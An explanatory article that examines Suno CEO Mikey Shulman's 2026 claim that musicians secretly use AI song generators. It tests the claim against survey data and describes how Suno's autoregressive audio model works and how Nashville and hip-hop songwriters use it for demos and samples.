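# Suno CEO Mikey Shulman's defence of AI music in the Guardian, January 2026

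## What Shulman told the Guardian, and what Suno is

On 19 January 2026 the Guardian published an interview with Mikey Shulman, co-founder and chief executive of Suno. The company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a service of the same name that generates whole songs, including vocals, from a typed description called a prompt. The three largest record companies, known as the majors (Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group), all sued Suno in 2024. By the time of the interview, Warner had settled and become a partner, while Universal and Sony were still in court.

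Shulman drew the most attention for saying that musicians use Suno and hide it: "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it". He called the company "the Ozempic of the music industry", after the diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight, often without telling their friends. Simpson's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry* covered the interview for the trade site MusicRadar.

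Shulman told the Guardian that he had heard the comparison from someone else. He had already used it on 7 November 2025 on TBPN, a talk show about the technology business, where he credited it to a contact in the music industry, according to TBPN Digest's *AI music is 'come for the gimmick, stay for the joy'* (2025). When he returned to the show on 26 March 2026, he named the class of drug instead of the brand, calling Suno "the GLP-1 of music" and again crediting someone else. TBPN Digest's *We're a consumer entertainment company, not an AI lab* (2026) adds that he declined to name any of the artists concerned, because they feared a backlash from the industry, and that he expected the silence to end once one major artist went public.

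In November Shulman had also given his own impression, saying that professional use had risen sharply within six months and that virtually every producer and songwriter he met now used Suno, at least for ideas and drafts. But the people he meets are not a random sample, because songwriters who hate Suno have little reason to meet him.

### The other claims

Shulman began his case by predicting that the next format in recorded music will be interactive, with people making and altering songs as well as playing them. He explained his reasoning at more length in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He said there that digital listening has barely changed in 25 years of streaming, whereas on any given day 90% of Suno's users create something. Most of them have no plans for the result, and he compared them to people who enjoy cooking even though a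 restaurant would serve them a better meal. In March he told TBPN that nearly a quarter of the songs on Suno are already covers, remixes or other reworkings of songs that users made there.

Shulman also told the Guardian that technology "pushes music forward", and that when it does, "new people get discovered" and "new genres get invented". He cited as a precedent sampling, the practice of building new tracks from pieces of old recordings.

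Shulman treated "slop", a dismissive name for AI output made in bulk with little care, as a matter of taste. The previous morning he had made a funny song with his four-year-old. He said a stranger might call it slop, but he loved it. He told Sequoia a similar story and conceded that almost nobody else would want to hear such a song. This only partly answers the critics, who were not complaining about songs that stay within the family.

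The Guardian also asked whether musicians would still need 10,000 hours of practice, the figure Malcolm Gladwell made famous in *Outliers*. Shulman thought they would, at least to make the best music in the world, though they might spend the hours on different skills.

His last claim was that Suno and the record industry gain more by working together than by fighting. He made the same point that month in an Associated Press profile, which the Boston radio station WBUR ran as *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*. He said music matters too much to culture to split into "an AI world and a non-AI world". He has since told Sequoia that people expect him to hate record labels or say they are finished, but that he regards them as some of the most important cultural institutions there are.

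### What he declined to answer

The Guardian pressed Shulman on Suno's training data, the recordings from which its model learns to generate music. He had said before that Suno trains on the "medium- and high-quality music we can find on the open internet". Most music online is under copyright, so the Guardian asked what "open" meant. "Copyright is a different thing," he replied. He would not give specifics, partly because of the lawsuits and partly because some of the answer was a trade secret.

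He had been a little more forthcoming in early 2024, before the major record labels sued. In *Making Transformers Sing*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, he said that Suno did not train on music alone, though he did not say whose music it had used. Realistic singing was then one of the model's weak points, and recordings of other kinds of human voice could help with it, much as English prose helps a model that writes computer code.

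Shulman also would not tell the Guardian whether Warner had received shares in Suno as part of their settlement, whether Suno had paid for its past use of Warner's recordings, or how the service would have to change.

Suno trained its models on copyrighted songs without a licence, meaning a rights holder's permission to use a work, usually given for payment. It maintains that this was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. Courts judge fair use on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The music industry "begs to differ" with Suno, as Billboard put it when introducing its own interview with Shulman. Shulman therefore has a plain legal motive for staying silent about sources, and nobody can infer much from his silence about what the data contained.

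### Shulman and the founding of Suno

Shulman trained as a physicist and plays music as a hobby. He started the piano at four, took up the bass at twelve and played in rock bands at school and university. He told Latent Space that he was an "aspiring mediocre musician", and says he still plays almost every day. Musicians have not always accepted him as one of their own, especially after he said on a podcast in January 2025 that most people do not enjoy most of the time they spend making music.

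Shulman's Harvard doctorate was on quantum computing, though by his own account he was only an okay physicist. He then joined Kensho, which built AI for the finance industry, as its first machine learning engineer and later became its head of machine learning. S&P Global bought Kensho for more than $500 million, according to 20VC's *Mikey Shulman, CEO @Suno* (2025).

Suno's other founders, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg, also came from Kensho. The four had worked there almost entirely on text, except for a system to transcribe earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Working on that system persuaded them that sound was more interesting than text and much further behind. They founded Suno in 2022 to build software that made sense of audio. They did not plan to generate music at first, because they had roughly estimated that good music would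 take perhaps a hundred times more computing power than they could use. Then they found a way to compress sound far more efficiently than they had expected, and the estimate no longer held.

The founders' first release, in April 2023, was Bark, a free model that turned text into speech. Advisers told them to stay with speech, which was the bigger market. But users kept trying to make songs with Bark, and the founders were staying up late doing much the same. Around September 2023 they put a music generator on the chat service Discord, copying the approach of the image generator Midjourney. They added a basic website around Thanksgiving, and within five days it had 90% of the traffic. This surprised Shulman, who had expected to stay on Discord for some time.

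Suno launched fully to the public on 20 December 2023, alongside a partnership that put it inside Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Guardian's statement that Suno began "just over two years ago" fits that launch, but the company was founded more than a year earlier.

### How a prompt becomes a song

Sequoia's interviewer gave the example of an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Suno first uses a large language model, the kind of text generator behind ChatGPT, to write the lyrics and fill in whatever the prompt leaves vague. The software also expands "'90s hip hop" into more detailed cues about genre and style. Suno's own music model then produces the sound from the lyrics and cues.

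Sound is hard to model because even a short recording contains so much data. A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Suno works with 48,000 of them per second, or about ten million for a song of three and a half minutes. *Neural audio codecs*, a tutorial from the French research laboratory Kyutai, describes a model that predicts such numbers one at a time. The model could take account of only the previous 2,048 numbers. Its recordings had 16,000 per second, so that covered 128 milliseconds, less than the length of one word. The output sounded vaguely like speech, but the words were unintelligible and the voice kept changing. The ten-second samples took half an hour to generate on a top-end AI chip.

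The remedy is to compress the sound before it reaches the model. An encoder, itself a trained neural network, replaces each short slice of audio with codes, called tokens, from a fixed list. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the audio from the tokens, and engineers train the two together until the rebuilt sound is close to the original. If the encoder cuts the number of steps per second by a factor of 100, the same window of 2,048 steps covers nearly 13 seconds of sound. Kyutai's tutorial describes the general technique. Suno keeps the details of its encoder secret, but Shulman told Latent Space that it resembles the open-source versions. Interviewed by Yang (2025) in *Inside Suno, the AI Music App*, he compared it to the MP3 format, which also shrinks audio files by discarding sound that listeners would hardly notice was missing.

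From here on the music model works much as a text model does. It takes the lyrics, the style cues and whatever tokens it has produced so far, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If c stands for the lyrics and cues, and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the song, the model gives a whole song the probability

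P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

and each factor on the right is one step of generation. The name for this method is autoregression, because every output becomes part of the next input. The decoder finally turns the tokens back into a sound wave. Since the tokens arrive in order, a song can start playing before the model has finished it. That was one reason Shulman gave in 2024 for keeping the models small: they have to produce music at least as fast as the user listens.

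The probabilities come from training, in which engineers feed the model tokens from real recordings and repeatedly adjust it until it predicts the next token well. Everything the model can do with a chorus or a snare drum comes from those recordings.

Suno's engineers build no music theory into the model, which has no list of instruments and no division between voice and accompaniment. Shulman argues that such rules would limit what it can produce. He told Sequoia that a model with the 12 tones of the Western octave built in could never produce a note outside them. He says users have used this freedom to make microtonal music, which uses intervals smaller than those on a piano, and trap with a sitar. He also says the models are best at country and pop, and suspects this is because those genres are more formulaic.

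A model trained only to predict the next token has no measure of which songs people like, and music has no correct answers to test it against, so Suno relies on its users. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), Shulman explained that the useful cases are those where the model rates two songs equally and a listener prefers one. Suno collects these preferences and trains later models on them, but they are noisy. Shulman told Yang that when a bug raised the waiting time from 10 seconds to 13, people liked their songs less, although the songs were no worse.

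The main alternative to autoregression is diffusion, the method behind many image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in repeated passes over the whole clip until a clean recording is left. When Suno was starting out, most music generators made clips of 10 or 12 seconds, and every competitor had crisper sound. Shulman admitted to Sequoia that one second was enough to identify a Suno song, because it sounded "like crap". The company accepted this because it wanted complete songs of three minutes or more, with lyrics that told a story, and an autoregressive model can extend a song to any length by continuing from what it has already produced.

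Shulman also thinks autoregression makes better music. In what he called the "cartoon version", autoregression gives you beautiful music that sounds badly recorded, and diffusion gives you well-recorded elevator music. He told Amplify that the theory behind this was not well developed, so it is best taken as a rule of thumb from someone who had already committed to autoregression. All these accounts predate v6, the set of models Suno released on 9 September 2026, which its chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company built from the ground up.

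### Money and users

Suno raised $250 million in November 2025, shortly before the Guardian interview, at a valuation of $2.45 billion. The newspaper reported that Suno had 1 million subscribers. The company's valuation has more than doubled since. Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 3 June that it had raised over $400 million more in a round led by Bond Capital.

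Revenue has grown too. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, published in September 2026, put Suno at more than 2 million paid subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nothing changed. Shulman gave TBPN the same two figures in March. It seems more likely that the Guardian's figure of 1 million subscribers was already old when the newspaper printed it than that the number doubled within about two months of the interview.

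Together the two numbers imply that the average subscriber pays about $150 a year. The company says more than 100 million people have tried Suno, up from 25 million in January 2025, so roughly one in fifty of them now pays for it. Suno was producing 7 million songs a day, according to an investor presentation that Billboard cited early in 2026.

Very little of this depends on the professionals Shulman mentioned in his Ozempic remark. He told Latent Space in early 2024 that Suno was "very much not focused" on them, and in March 2026 he was still turning away advertising agencies that wanted music for their campaigns. On TBPN in November 2025, where he made the Ozempic remark, he said that professional content creators were a mid-single-digit percentage of users and brought in about as much revenue per person as everyone else. If that share holds among subscribers, about 100,000 of the 2 million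 are professionals of some kind. Those "content creators" may well include people who make videos and only need a soundtrack.

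## How many musicians use AI, and how many hide it

When Shulman compared Suno to Ozempic, he claimed that musicians all use Suno and keep quiet about it. Since 2023, music companies and the societies that collect songwriters' royalties have run at least a dozen surveys on AI, which allow a rough check of both claims. Most of the questions concern AI in general rather than Suno, and many respondents were customers of the company that paid for the survey.

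### How many use AI

The highest figure comes from LANDR, which sells automated mastering, the final processing of a recording before release. LANDR polled 1,241 music makers from its own community online over one week in autumn 2025, and *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) reports that 87% used AI somewhere in their workflow. The survey's list of 52 uses was broad and included designing cover art and researching audiences. *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*, an article Ari's Take produced with LANDR, reports that 79% used AI for technical jobs such as mixing and mastering, 66% for creative ones and 52% for visuals and promotion. LANDR's mastering tool uses AI, so a customer could have been counted in the 87% just for using it.

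Moises, which makes an app for practising music and separating recordings into their parts, paid the research publication Water & Music to survey 1,525 musicians in November and December 2025. Moises' *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) reports that 67% said they had used AI for music-related work in the last 12 months, while the rest said they had not or were unsure. The figure was 78% among professionals and 60% among hobbyists. But Water & Music counted as a professional anyone who earned some income from music and did not identify as a hobbyist, which could include a guitarist with one paid gig a month.

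Muse Group's *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026) surveyed 1,200 users of the company's products, which include the guitar site Ultimate Guitar, the notation program MuseScore and the audio editor Audacity. About 70% said they had used an AI feature in a music tool in the past three months. Only 7.9% of the sample described themselves as professionals. Respondents also counted different things as "AI features". About 40% thought of software that creates new material, 32% of technical help such as cleaning up a recording, and 19% of suggestions, while 9% were not sure.

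A fourth survey, of almost 1,200 people, measured how often they use AI. Sonarworks, which sells correction software for speakers and headphones and has recently added an AI vocalist, commissioned it from the recording magazine Sound On Sound. Inglis reported in *AI & Music Tech In 2026* that one in five used AI regularly, around half used it occasionally or experimentally, and fewer than one in five had no interest in it. Regular use seems the fairest test of Shulman's comparison with Ozempic, because being "on" a drug means taking it regularly.

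### What they use it for

A musician who uses AI regularly may never have used Suno. Water & Music asked the 1,021 AI users in the Moises survey which of 17 tasks they had used AI for in the past year. The most common, at 71%, was stem separation, which means splitting a finished recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass. A singer might do this to get a backing track, or a bass player to hear a line more clearly. Practice came next at 44%, followed by generating an accompaniment (40%), mixing and mastering (32%), and ideas for melodies or chords (28%). Generating a full song from a text prompt, which Suno is known for, came sixth at 24%.

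That 24% is a share of the AI users, not of all the musicians in the survey:

0.24 × 1,021 ≈ 245 people

245 ÷ 1,525 ≈ 16%

About one respondent in six (245 people, or 16%) had generated a full song in the past year, assuming that none of the 504 who answered "no" or "unsure" had done so. Some of the 245 will have used one of Suno's competitors. But the 16% may leave out some Suno users, because Suno can also build on a recording that the user uploads, and a songwriter who used it that way might have ticked "accompaniment" or "melody ideas" instead. The survey doesn't show how many did. A third of the sample did not report using AI at all, so "everybody" is wrong even among people whom an AI company recruited mostly from its own following.

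LANDR's results are similar. Among its respondents, 29% used song generators, mostly to make parts such as vocals or drums, and 13% had made an entire song, according to Ari's Take. Rowland reports in *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI* that 51% of beginners used song generators, against one in four professionals. Rowland works for LANDR, but this finding doesn't obviously help a company that wants professional customers. Together with the Moises result, it tentatively suggests that professionals use more AI than amateurs overall but less of the kind that Suno sells, though the two samples differ. Still, it counts against Shulman's remark, which was about professionals.

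Tracklib, which has the opposite commercial interest, got much lower numbers. It licenses old recordings to producers for sampling and promotes its catalogue as human-made. It asked 1,734 producers, "Do you currently use AI in your music production?" Tracklib (2025) reported that 32% did and that 6% used tools that create songs from prompts. Most (82%) opposed making full songs that way, but 57% favoured assistive uses such as stem separation and mastering.

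The Australian and New Zealand royalty society APRA AMCOS commissioned a larger survey from the consultancy Goldmedia in 2024. Of about 4,260 members who answered, 38% said they had "used AI technologies in [their] work with music and creation in general", but only 14% had used AI in the creative part of their work (Goldmedia, 2024). Of those 600 people, 23% had composed complete songs with prompts at least occasionally. That is about 138 people, or 3% of everyone who answered. Among the AI users, 51% used it rarely and another 15% had tried it only once. These figures are the oldest of the set, and song generators have improved a good deal since.

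Musicians are also less accepting of AI when it does the whole job. Muse Group found that 70% of its users thought it acceptable for AI to clean up audio, but only 32% thought it acceptable for AI to automatically finish a piece or song. Another 30% found that unacceptable, and the remaining 38% were in between. A professional who uses Suno can expect disapproval from some colleagues and indifference from others.

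### Who answered

The Sonarworks survey probably attracted too many AI enthusiasts and opponents, because anyone indifferent to AI had little reason to spend eight minutes on it. Researchers can safely generalise from a random sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Sound On Sound's *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey* was instead open to anyone who wanted to answer questions on "how AI is changing music". The prizes included headphones and a package for Sonarworks' own AI vocalist. Inglis was confident that the results were representative because over 70% of respondents were working professionals with more than ten years' experience, but that experience doesn't show that they resembled the rest of the trade.

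Roughly 80% of the 1,525 respondents came from Moises' own users and followers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, but that margin doesn't account for any bias this recruitment introduced into Moises' 67%. Water & Music acknowledged that the sample "does not represent every musician" and presented it as an early sign of where the market is going. The 71% for stem separation is probably the most inflated number in the survey, since stem separation is one of the Moises app's main features. The 16% for full songs could be too high or too low. People who download an AI app are more willing than most to try another, but many of them wanted help with practising and may have no interest in writing songs.

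The table shows the likely direction of error in each survey. The column on whole songs gives a share of all respondents, including those who don't use AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Use AI | Made whole songs from prompts | Likely error in the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | Community of an AI mastering company | 87% | 13% | Much too high |
| Muse Group | Users of its music software | 70% | No figure | Too high, as it omits musicians who avoid software |
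| Moises | Mostly followers of its AI app | 67% | 16% | Too high |
| Sonarworks | Volunteers, mostly experienced professionals | 20% regularly | No figure, but 21% use composition tools | Unclear, as the topic attracted both camps |
| Tracklib | Producers, for a company that licenses samples | 32% | 6% | Probably too low |
| Goldmedia | Members of a royalty society, 2024 | 38% | 3% | Too low for today |

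In 2023, the music distributor Ditto found that almost 60% of the 1,300 artists it surveyed used AI. Surveys that year found much lower shares at TuneCore, a rival distributor (27% of 1,558), and Pirate, a studio chain (25% of 1,141). With samples this large, chance alone cannot explain the gap between Ditto's figure and the other two, so differences in wording and clientele must account for most of it.

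Royalty societies are in a better position to run such surveys because they sell no AI tools and have lists of their members. For *AI in the Music Industry 2025* (2025), the Finnish society Teosto emailed every member and also spread the link through partners and social media. Around the turn of 2025, 1,108 people replied. *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026), from ArtistDirect, reports that 47% of them had used AI, compared with 34% of 1,257 creators for the Spanish society SGAE. But these samples may overrepresent opponents of AI if worry drives people to answer. GEMA and SACEM, the German and French societies, took the number of replies to their joint survey, over 15,000, as evidence of how worried their members were.

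The society surveys suggest that a third to a half of songwriters had tried AI for something by early 2025. The share must be higher now. TONO's *The Year That Became a KI Crossroads* (2026) reports that more and more members of the Norwegian society used AI to make music during 2025, even as they grew more sceptical of it. Perhaps one musician in ten had made whole songs with AI by the time of the Guardian interview. That is a guess based on four imperfect figures between 3% and 16%, but it would have to be very wrong for the true answer to be "everybody".

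Shulman might reply that he was talking about top professional songwriters and producers. None of these surveys isolates that group, and Suno could be far more common among them. He also said that professional use had risen sharply within six months, a change too quick for one-off surveys to measure. LANDR's survey comes closest to measuring it, with 69% of respondents saying they used more AI tools than a year earlier.

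### How many hide it

Two surveys appear to contradict each other on how many musicians hide their use of AI. Inglis reported that only 6% of the Sonarworks respondents would prefer to conceal it deliberately. But Pirate's *Over Half Of Musicians Will Conceal AI Use* found that only 48% of 1,141 artists in Britain, the United States and Germany would tell listeners that AI had helped to create a song. The Pirate survey is much older; Complete Music Update (2023) covered it in November of that year. Attitudes may have relaxed since, although the choice of answers could explain most of the gap even if attitudes have not changed.

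Sonarworks' respondents could choose "situational disclosure", meaning they would admit to using AI if someone asked. A large majority chose either that or full transparency. Pirate counted those who confirmed that they would tell listeners, and its headline treated everyone else as hiding their use of AI. If 48 out of 100 musicians would announce that they used AI, 46 would admit it if asked and 6 would hide it, Pirate would count 52 as hiding it and Sonarworks would count 6.

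The press then overstated Pirate's results. MusicRadar's *Using AI could become a dirty little secret* reported that the remaining 52% would not tell their listeners, though some of them may have been undecided. Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results* reported that 53% said worry about the audience's reaction would stop them from declaring AI, whereas Pirate's own account says only that 53% were worried about the reaction. Three-quarters of Pirate's artists had also never tried AI in production, so most of them were predicting what they would do.

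The kind of AI use also matters. MusicRadar pointed out that few people would feel a need to hide using an AI mixing plug-in, but many would consider it lazy to release an unedited generated track. Respondents to several of the surveys could have had either in mind. In the Sonarworks survey, many producers wanted disclosure to depend on context because they feared that audiences would not distinguish AI that cleans up a recording from AI that writes the music.

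Social desirability, the tendency of people in surveys to give answers that reflect well on them, also pushes down figures like this 6%. Few respondents like to tick a box that describes them as deliberately deceptive, and someone who hides AI from a record label might well hide it from a magazine. Sonarworks had heard something quite different a few months earlier, when it interviewed more than 100 music professionals and consumers. Its chief executive, Helmuts Bems, told Bova (2025), in *‘You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It’*, that professionals with deadlines had mostly tried AI and found it helpful, but that they "do not want to publicly talk about it". He had also heard many anecdotes of artists passing off AI songs to labels as their own. This is weak evidence about numbers, because Bems sells an AI product and was summarising conversations, not counting answers. Still, his account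 is close to Shulman's, and he has no stake in Suno.

Shulman said that nobody wants to talk about it, not that everyone would lie. A producer who uses Suno, never brings it up and would admit it if asked fits his description, and Sonarworks would have classed that producer under situational disclosure. The 6% figure therefore weakens his claim less than it seems to.

In the Tracklib survey, 83% of producers wanted AI disclosure to be mandatory for producers, but this is weak evidence of how many disclose their own use. People often want rules that they would not follow themselves. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reported that half of the general public would publish such work without saying so, while believing that others should disclose it.

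The best evidence on concealment comes from comparing what musicians declare with their recordings. SubmitHub, a service through which artists pitch songs to playlists and blogs, asks whether they used AI and runs each track through its own detector. *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reported that 31% of artists whose tracks the detector flagged had claimed to use no AI. They had a reason to deny it, because curators on SubmitHub can refuse AI music, and they approved only 16% of the tracks that the detector rated as very likely to be AI, against 31% of the others.

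Simpson's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* suggests that either some producers are too ashamed to admit using AI, or the detector wrongly flags human work. SubmitHub says a third party measured the detector's accuracy at 99.4%. About 11% of recent uploads scored as very likely AI, or around 110 in every 1,000. If the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human recordings, only about 5 of those 110 would be mistakes. That is under 5% of flagged tracks, far too few to explain the 31% denial rate. The detector may be less accurate on real submissions than on a test set, particularly where a person has reworked the AI audio. Some artists may also have bought a beat or sample without knowing it was made with AI. Even so, honest error seems unlikely to account for most of the denials.

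This puts the rate of outright denial on SubmitHub below a third, several times higher than the 6% who told Sonarworks they would conceal their use of AI. However, SubmitHub's flagged artists include many who make only fully generated tracks, while Sonarworks heard mainly from experienced producers. An artist who admits on a submission form to using AI may also never tell listeners, so the number who keep quiet in public could be well above the number who deny it on the form.

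### What a better survey would need

A survey that could test Shulman's remark would start from a list that no AI company had compiled, such as the members of royalty societies or musicians' unions. The researchers would draw names at random, follow up with people who did not reply and publish the response rate. They would also sample extra people who earn most of their living from writing or producing, because an ordinary sample contains too few of them. Respondents would not know who was paying for the survey. An outside firm ran Berklee College of Music's *In Sync*, a 2026 study of music and video, without telling participants who had funded it.

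The questions would name Suno and cover what the respondent did with it, how often, and whether any of the result reached a released song. They would then cover whom the respondent had told, with separate answers for co-writers, labels and listeners. Asking about the last song released would be better than asking what someone might do in future. Repeating the questions every six months would show whether use is growing as fast as Shulman believes.

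Musicians would still be inclined to give flattering answers to direct questions, but researchers who study tax evasion and other awkward subjects avoid this problem with a list experiment. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a deadline this year", and each person reports how many are true, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have released a song made partly with Suno and not told the label". If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% have released such a song without telling the label.

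However, the method needs many respondents. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement around the average, a sample of 1,200, like those of Sonarworks and Muse Group, would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A sample of 15,000, the size of GEMA and SACEM's joint survey, would reduce it to about 3.

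## Songwriters who make demos with Suno

The best support for Shulman's remark comes from professional songwriters, especially in Nashville. In 2025 Patrick Irwin, who had moved to Nashville the year before, was working on a country song with Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater. One of his co-writers uploaded a voice memo of a guitar and a voice to Suno and prompted it for traditional country with a male singer. About 30 seconds later they had two produced versions with drums, bass, electric guitars and harmony vocals. The speed astonished and disturbed Irwin. Charlie Harding told the story in The Verge in December 2025, in an article that Digitpatrox reposted as *The future of country music is here, and it’s AI*.

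The three writers had made a demo, a rough recording used to pitch a song. Harding found that few professionals in Nashville had tried such tools at the start of 2024, but songwriters and producers had embraced them in the six months before the article. Shulman had described the same sudden rise in November. Harding's account is independent of Shulman's, since Suno would not comment for the article. No label or major publisher would comment either.

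### From the writing room to the singer

Many country singers record songs that other people wrote. The writers finish a song, make a demo and play it to a publisher, a company that pitches songs in return for a share of the songs' earnings. The publisher sends the demo to labels and managers, some of whom pass it on to the singer. A singer who likes the song "cuts" it, recording a new version with other musicians. Jon Sherwood, who wrote the Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs hit "Backup Plan", told Harding that two years was the fastest he had seen a song go from the writing session to country radio.

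Songwriters use Suno instead of recording demos. They still mostly write the words and tune themselves, because they find Suno's lyrics full of clichés, and use the software to turn a voice memo into a full-band version. Some send a singer a demo in an AI copy of that singer's voice. Dustin Lynch's manager confirmed that Lynch receives these. Publishers have also started running forgotten songs from their catalogues through Suno in case a new style makes them saleable.

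RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City*, a songwriter's first-person account, describes a pitch night where about a hundred people queued for fifty places. A publisher's representative heard only the first 90 seconds of each song and took away perhaps half a dozen, with no promise to play them again. The Suno demos began about a dozen songs in. The playing and singing were superb but the songs were poor, and a man in the audience muttered that he had spotted the first one within ten seconds.

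The people in that room weren't fooled by polish, but songwriters may still find it hard to do without. Once anyone can have a slick demo for a few dollars, a rough one can look like a lack of effort, so even writers who dislike Suno have a reason to use it. Suno's speed adds to the pressure to use it. Maggie Reaves, a songwriter with a publishing deal, had one day to write something for a major artist. She wrote the song, "threw it in Suno" and sent it to her publisher, who called it perfect and said it was going straight to the artist.

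### What a demo costs

A Nashville writer would normally pay a "track guy", a producer who puts together the whole recording, $500 to $1,000 for a professional demo. Reaves used to save up to have songs demoed at $500 each. She writes about 200 songs a year and now pays Suno $96 a year. To demo all of them, she would pay:

With a track guy: 200 × $500 = $100,000 a year

With Suno: $96 a year, or about 48 cents a song

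Harding wrote that demoing everything could cost Reaves "tens of thousands of dollars" a year, a low estimate at those prices. But Reaves never spent close to $100,000, so she isn't saving that much. If, for illustration, she used to pay for ten demos a year, Suno saves her about $4,900 and gives her another 190 demos that no musician would have been hired to play.

The subscription price also excludes the writer's time. The songwriter in RealClearBooks, who had a $15 subscription, made many versions of one song, including a promising one ruined by a hideous drum sound in the second verse. Two were worth keeping, so the writer downloaded their instruments as separate tracks, combined the best parts and sang the lead vocal over them. Even so, the same polish would once have taken thousands of dollars and a couple of days with a producer, engineers and session musicians.

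Harding thought Suno's output sounded like an over-compressed MP3, with a grainy voice. Reaves considers about 70% of it good enough to play in the car. That quality is enough for a demo, because the singer will record the song again.

Demo budgets were shrinking before Suno arrived. Kenny Greenberg, a guitarist who has been in Nashville since the 1970s, told the music commentator Bob Lefsetz that publishers used to sign writers readily and pay for a band to record their demos, and that "all that's gone". Lefsetz (2026) reports in *Suno Demos* that many Nashville writers have turned to Suno instead. Writers were already paying for their own demos, which helps to explain why they switched so fast.

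Greenberg also described a studio session with the country star Kenny Chesney, who played him a demo and asked him to copy one instrument's sound exactly. Greenberg had to explain that it was a Suno demo and that the instrument didn't exist. The sound was a blend of guitar and keyboard, and he could only get close to it. Suno can therefore influence a record even when the record contains none of its audio and the artist doesn't know the demo was made with it.

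Three songwriters wrote "Say La V" without AI and sent the country singer Joe Nichols a demo that he knew was made with Suno. He turned the song down as "too pop", but kept humming it and released a more country version on 17 July 2026. Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools* reports that he also puts his own songs into Suno to hear whether they come out as gospel or bluegrass, but doesn't let it build anything for him.

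### Pop and hip-hop

A Rolling Stone investigation published early in 2026 found much the same among pop songwriters, according to The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*. Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, got a text from a "big star" looking for songs. She fed her lyrics and chords into an AI tool and sent back a polished demo almost at once, and the star wanted to record it.

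Michelle Lewis, who has written for Cher and co-founded the advocacy group Songwriters of North America, said writers in both Nashville and Los Angeles make demos with Suno and privately call it "kind of awesome". They can write alone, without paying a producer or splitting the copyright. Keeping the whole copyright may be worth more than saving the demo fee. If three people write a hit and share it equally, each gets a third of the songwriting income for as long as the copyright lasts, whereas someone who writes alone with Suno keeps all of it. Lewis runs a group that defends songwriters, so she had little reason to praise the software.

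In hip-hop, the AI-made part can end up in the finished record. Producers who sample old soul and funk records normally need permission from the owners of both the recording and the song. Some now generate an imitation of a 1960s or 1970s record and sample that instead. Eric Olson, a Nashville publisher, told Harding that with samples from Suno he also doesn't have to worry that somebody else has already used the same passage. In an early and well-publicised case, Metro Boomin built his 2024 beat "BBL Drizzy" on an AI-generated song by Willonius Hatcher. Fortune (2024) reported warnings at the time that such free samples would take work away from musicians.

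The most quoted number in the Rolling Stone investigation came from Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime sound engineer, who put the share of sample-based hip-hop now made with AI samples at "more than half". The Verge Today (2026) reproduces a passage saying that he "guesses" this. His experience makes him well placed to guess, and he isn't promoting AI music. Okayplayer's *Young Guru, Hip-Hop’s Tech-Forward Innovator, Shares His Concerns with AI* quotes him calling it dangerous and siding with "the Luddites". But opponents of a technology can overestimate its spread as easily as its makers can. His figure also covers only hip-hop that uses samples, and producers may have made the AI samples with one of Suno's competitors.

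### Why they keep quiet

In October 2025 the singer Teddy Swims told an audience at the SXSW festival in Sydney that his producers had used AI to change one word of a lyric, which saved him from returning to the studio to sing the line 15 times. He called AI "a beautiful tool" when used correctly (Alston, 2025, *Teddy Swims Says He Uses AI to Make Music*). He also said he would finish a song on acoustic guitar and upload it to hear how it sounded as country or rock and roll, according to MusicRadar's *Teddy Swims admits he’s used AI on his own material*.

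These are modest uses, and in the same appearance Swims and his manager called for artists to be fairly paid (McNamara, 2025, *Teddy Swims and Manager Luke Conway Speak Out on AI*). Swims still faced heavy criticism, and The Decoder describes his case as a cautionary tale for the industry. Nichols had a similar reception on a smaller scale. One reader of Saving Country Music praised his candour but swore never to listen to "Say La V" or anything else he released.

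Some of the hostility comes from other musicians. In March 2026 the singer SZA said she felt "at war" with AI, and a month earlier several artists' rights groups published an open letter called "Say No To Suno", according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The lawsuits are also awkward, because when the two investigations came out, Universal and Sony were suing Suno over their recordings while writers were using it to pitch songs to the industry's stars.

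Songwriters who don't disclose their use of AI face little risk. The major labels have no software that reliably detects AI music, so they trust artists and producers to tell them, which The Decoder calls an "honor system". Companies that license songs for films and advertisements have stricter rules. Grayson Sanders, who runs the licensing technology company Chordal, told American Songwriter's *From Studio to Stage* that many large buyers allow AI in demos but make the seller attest that the final recording contains none. He added that this "can be hard to verify".

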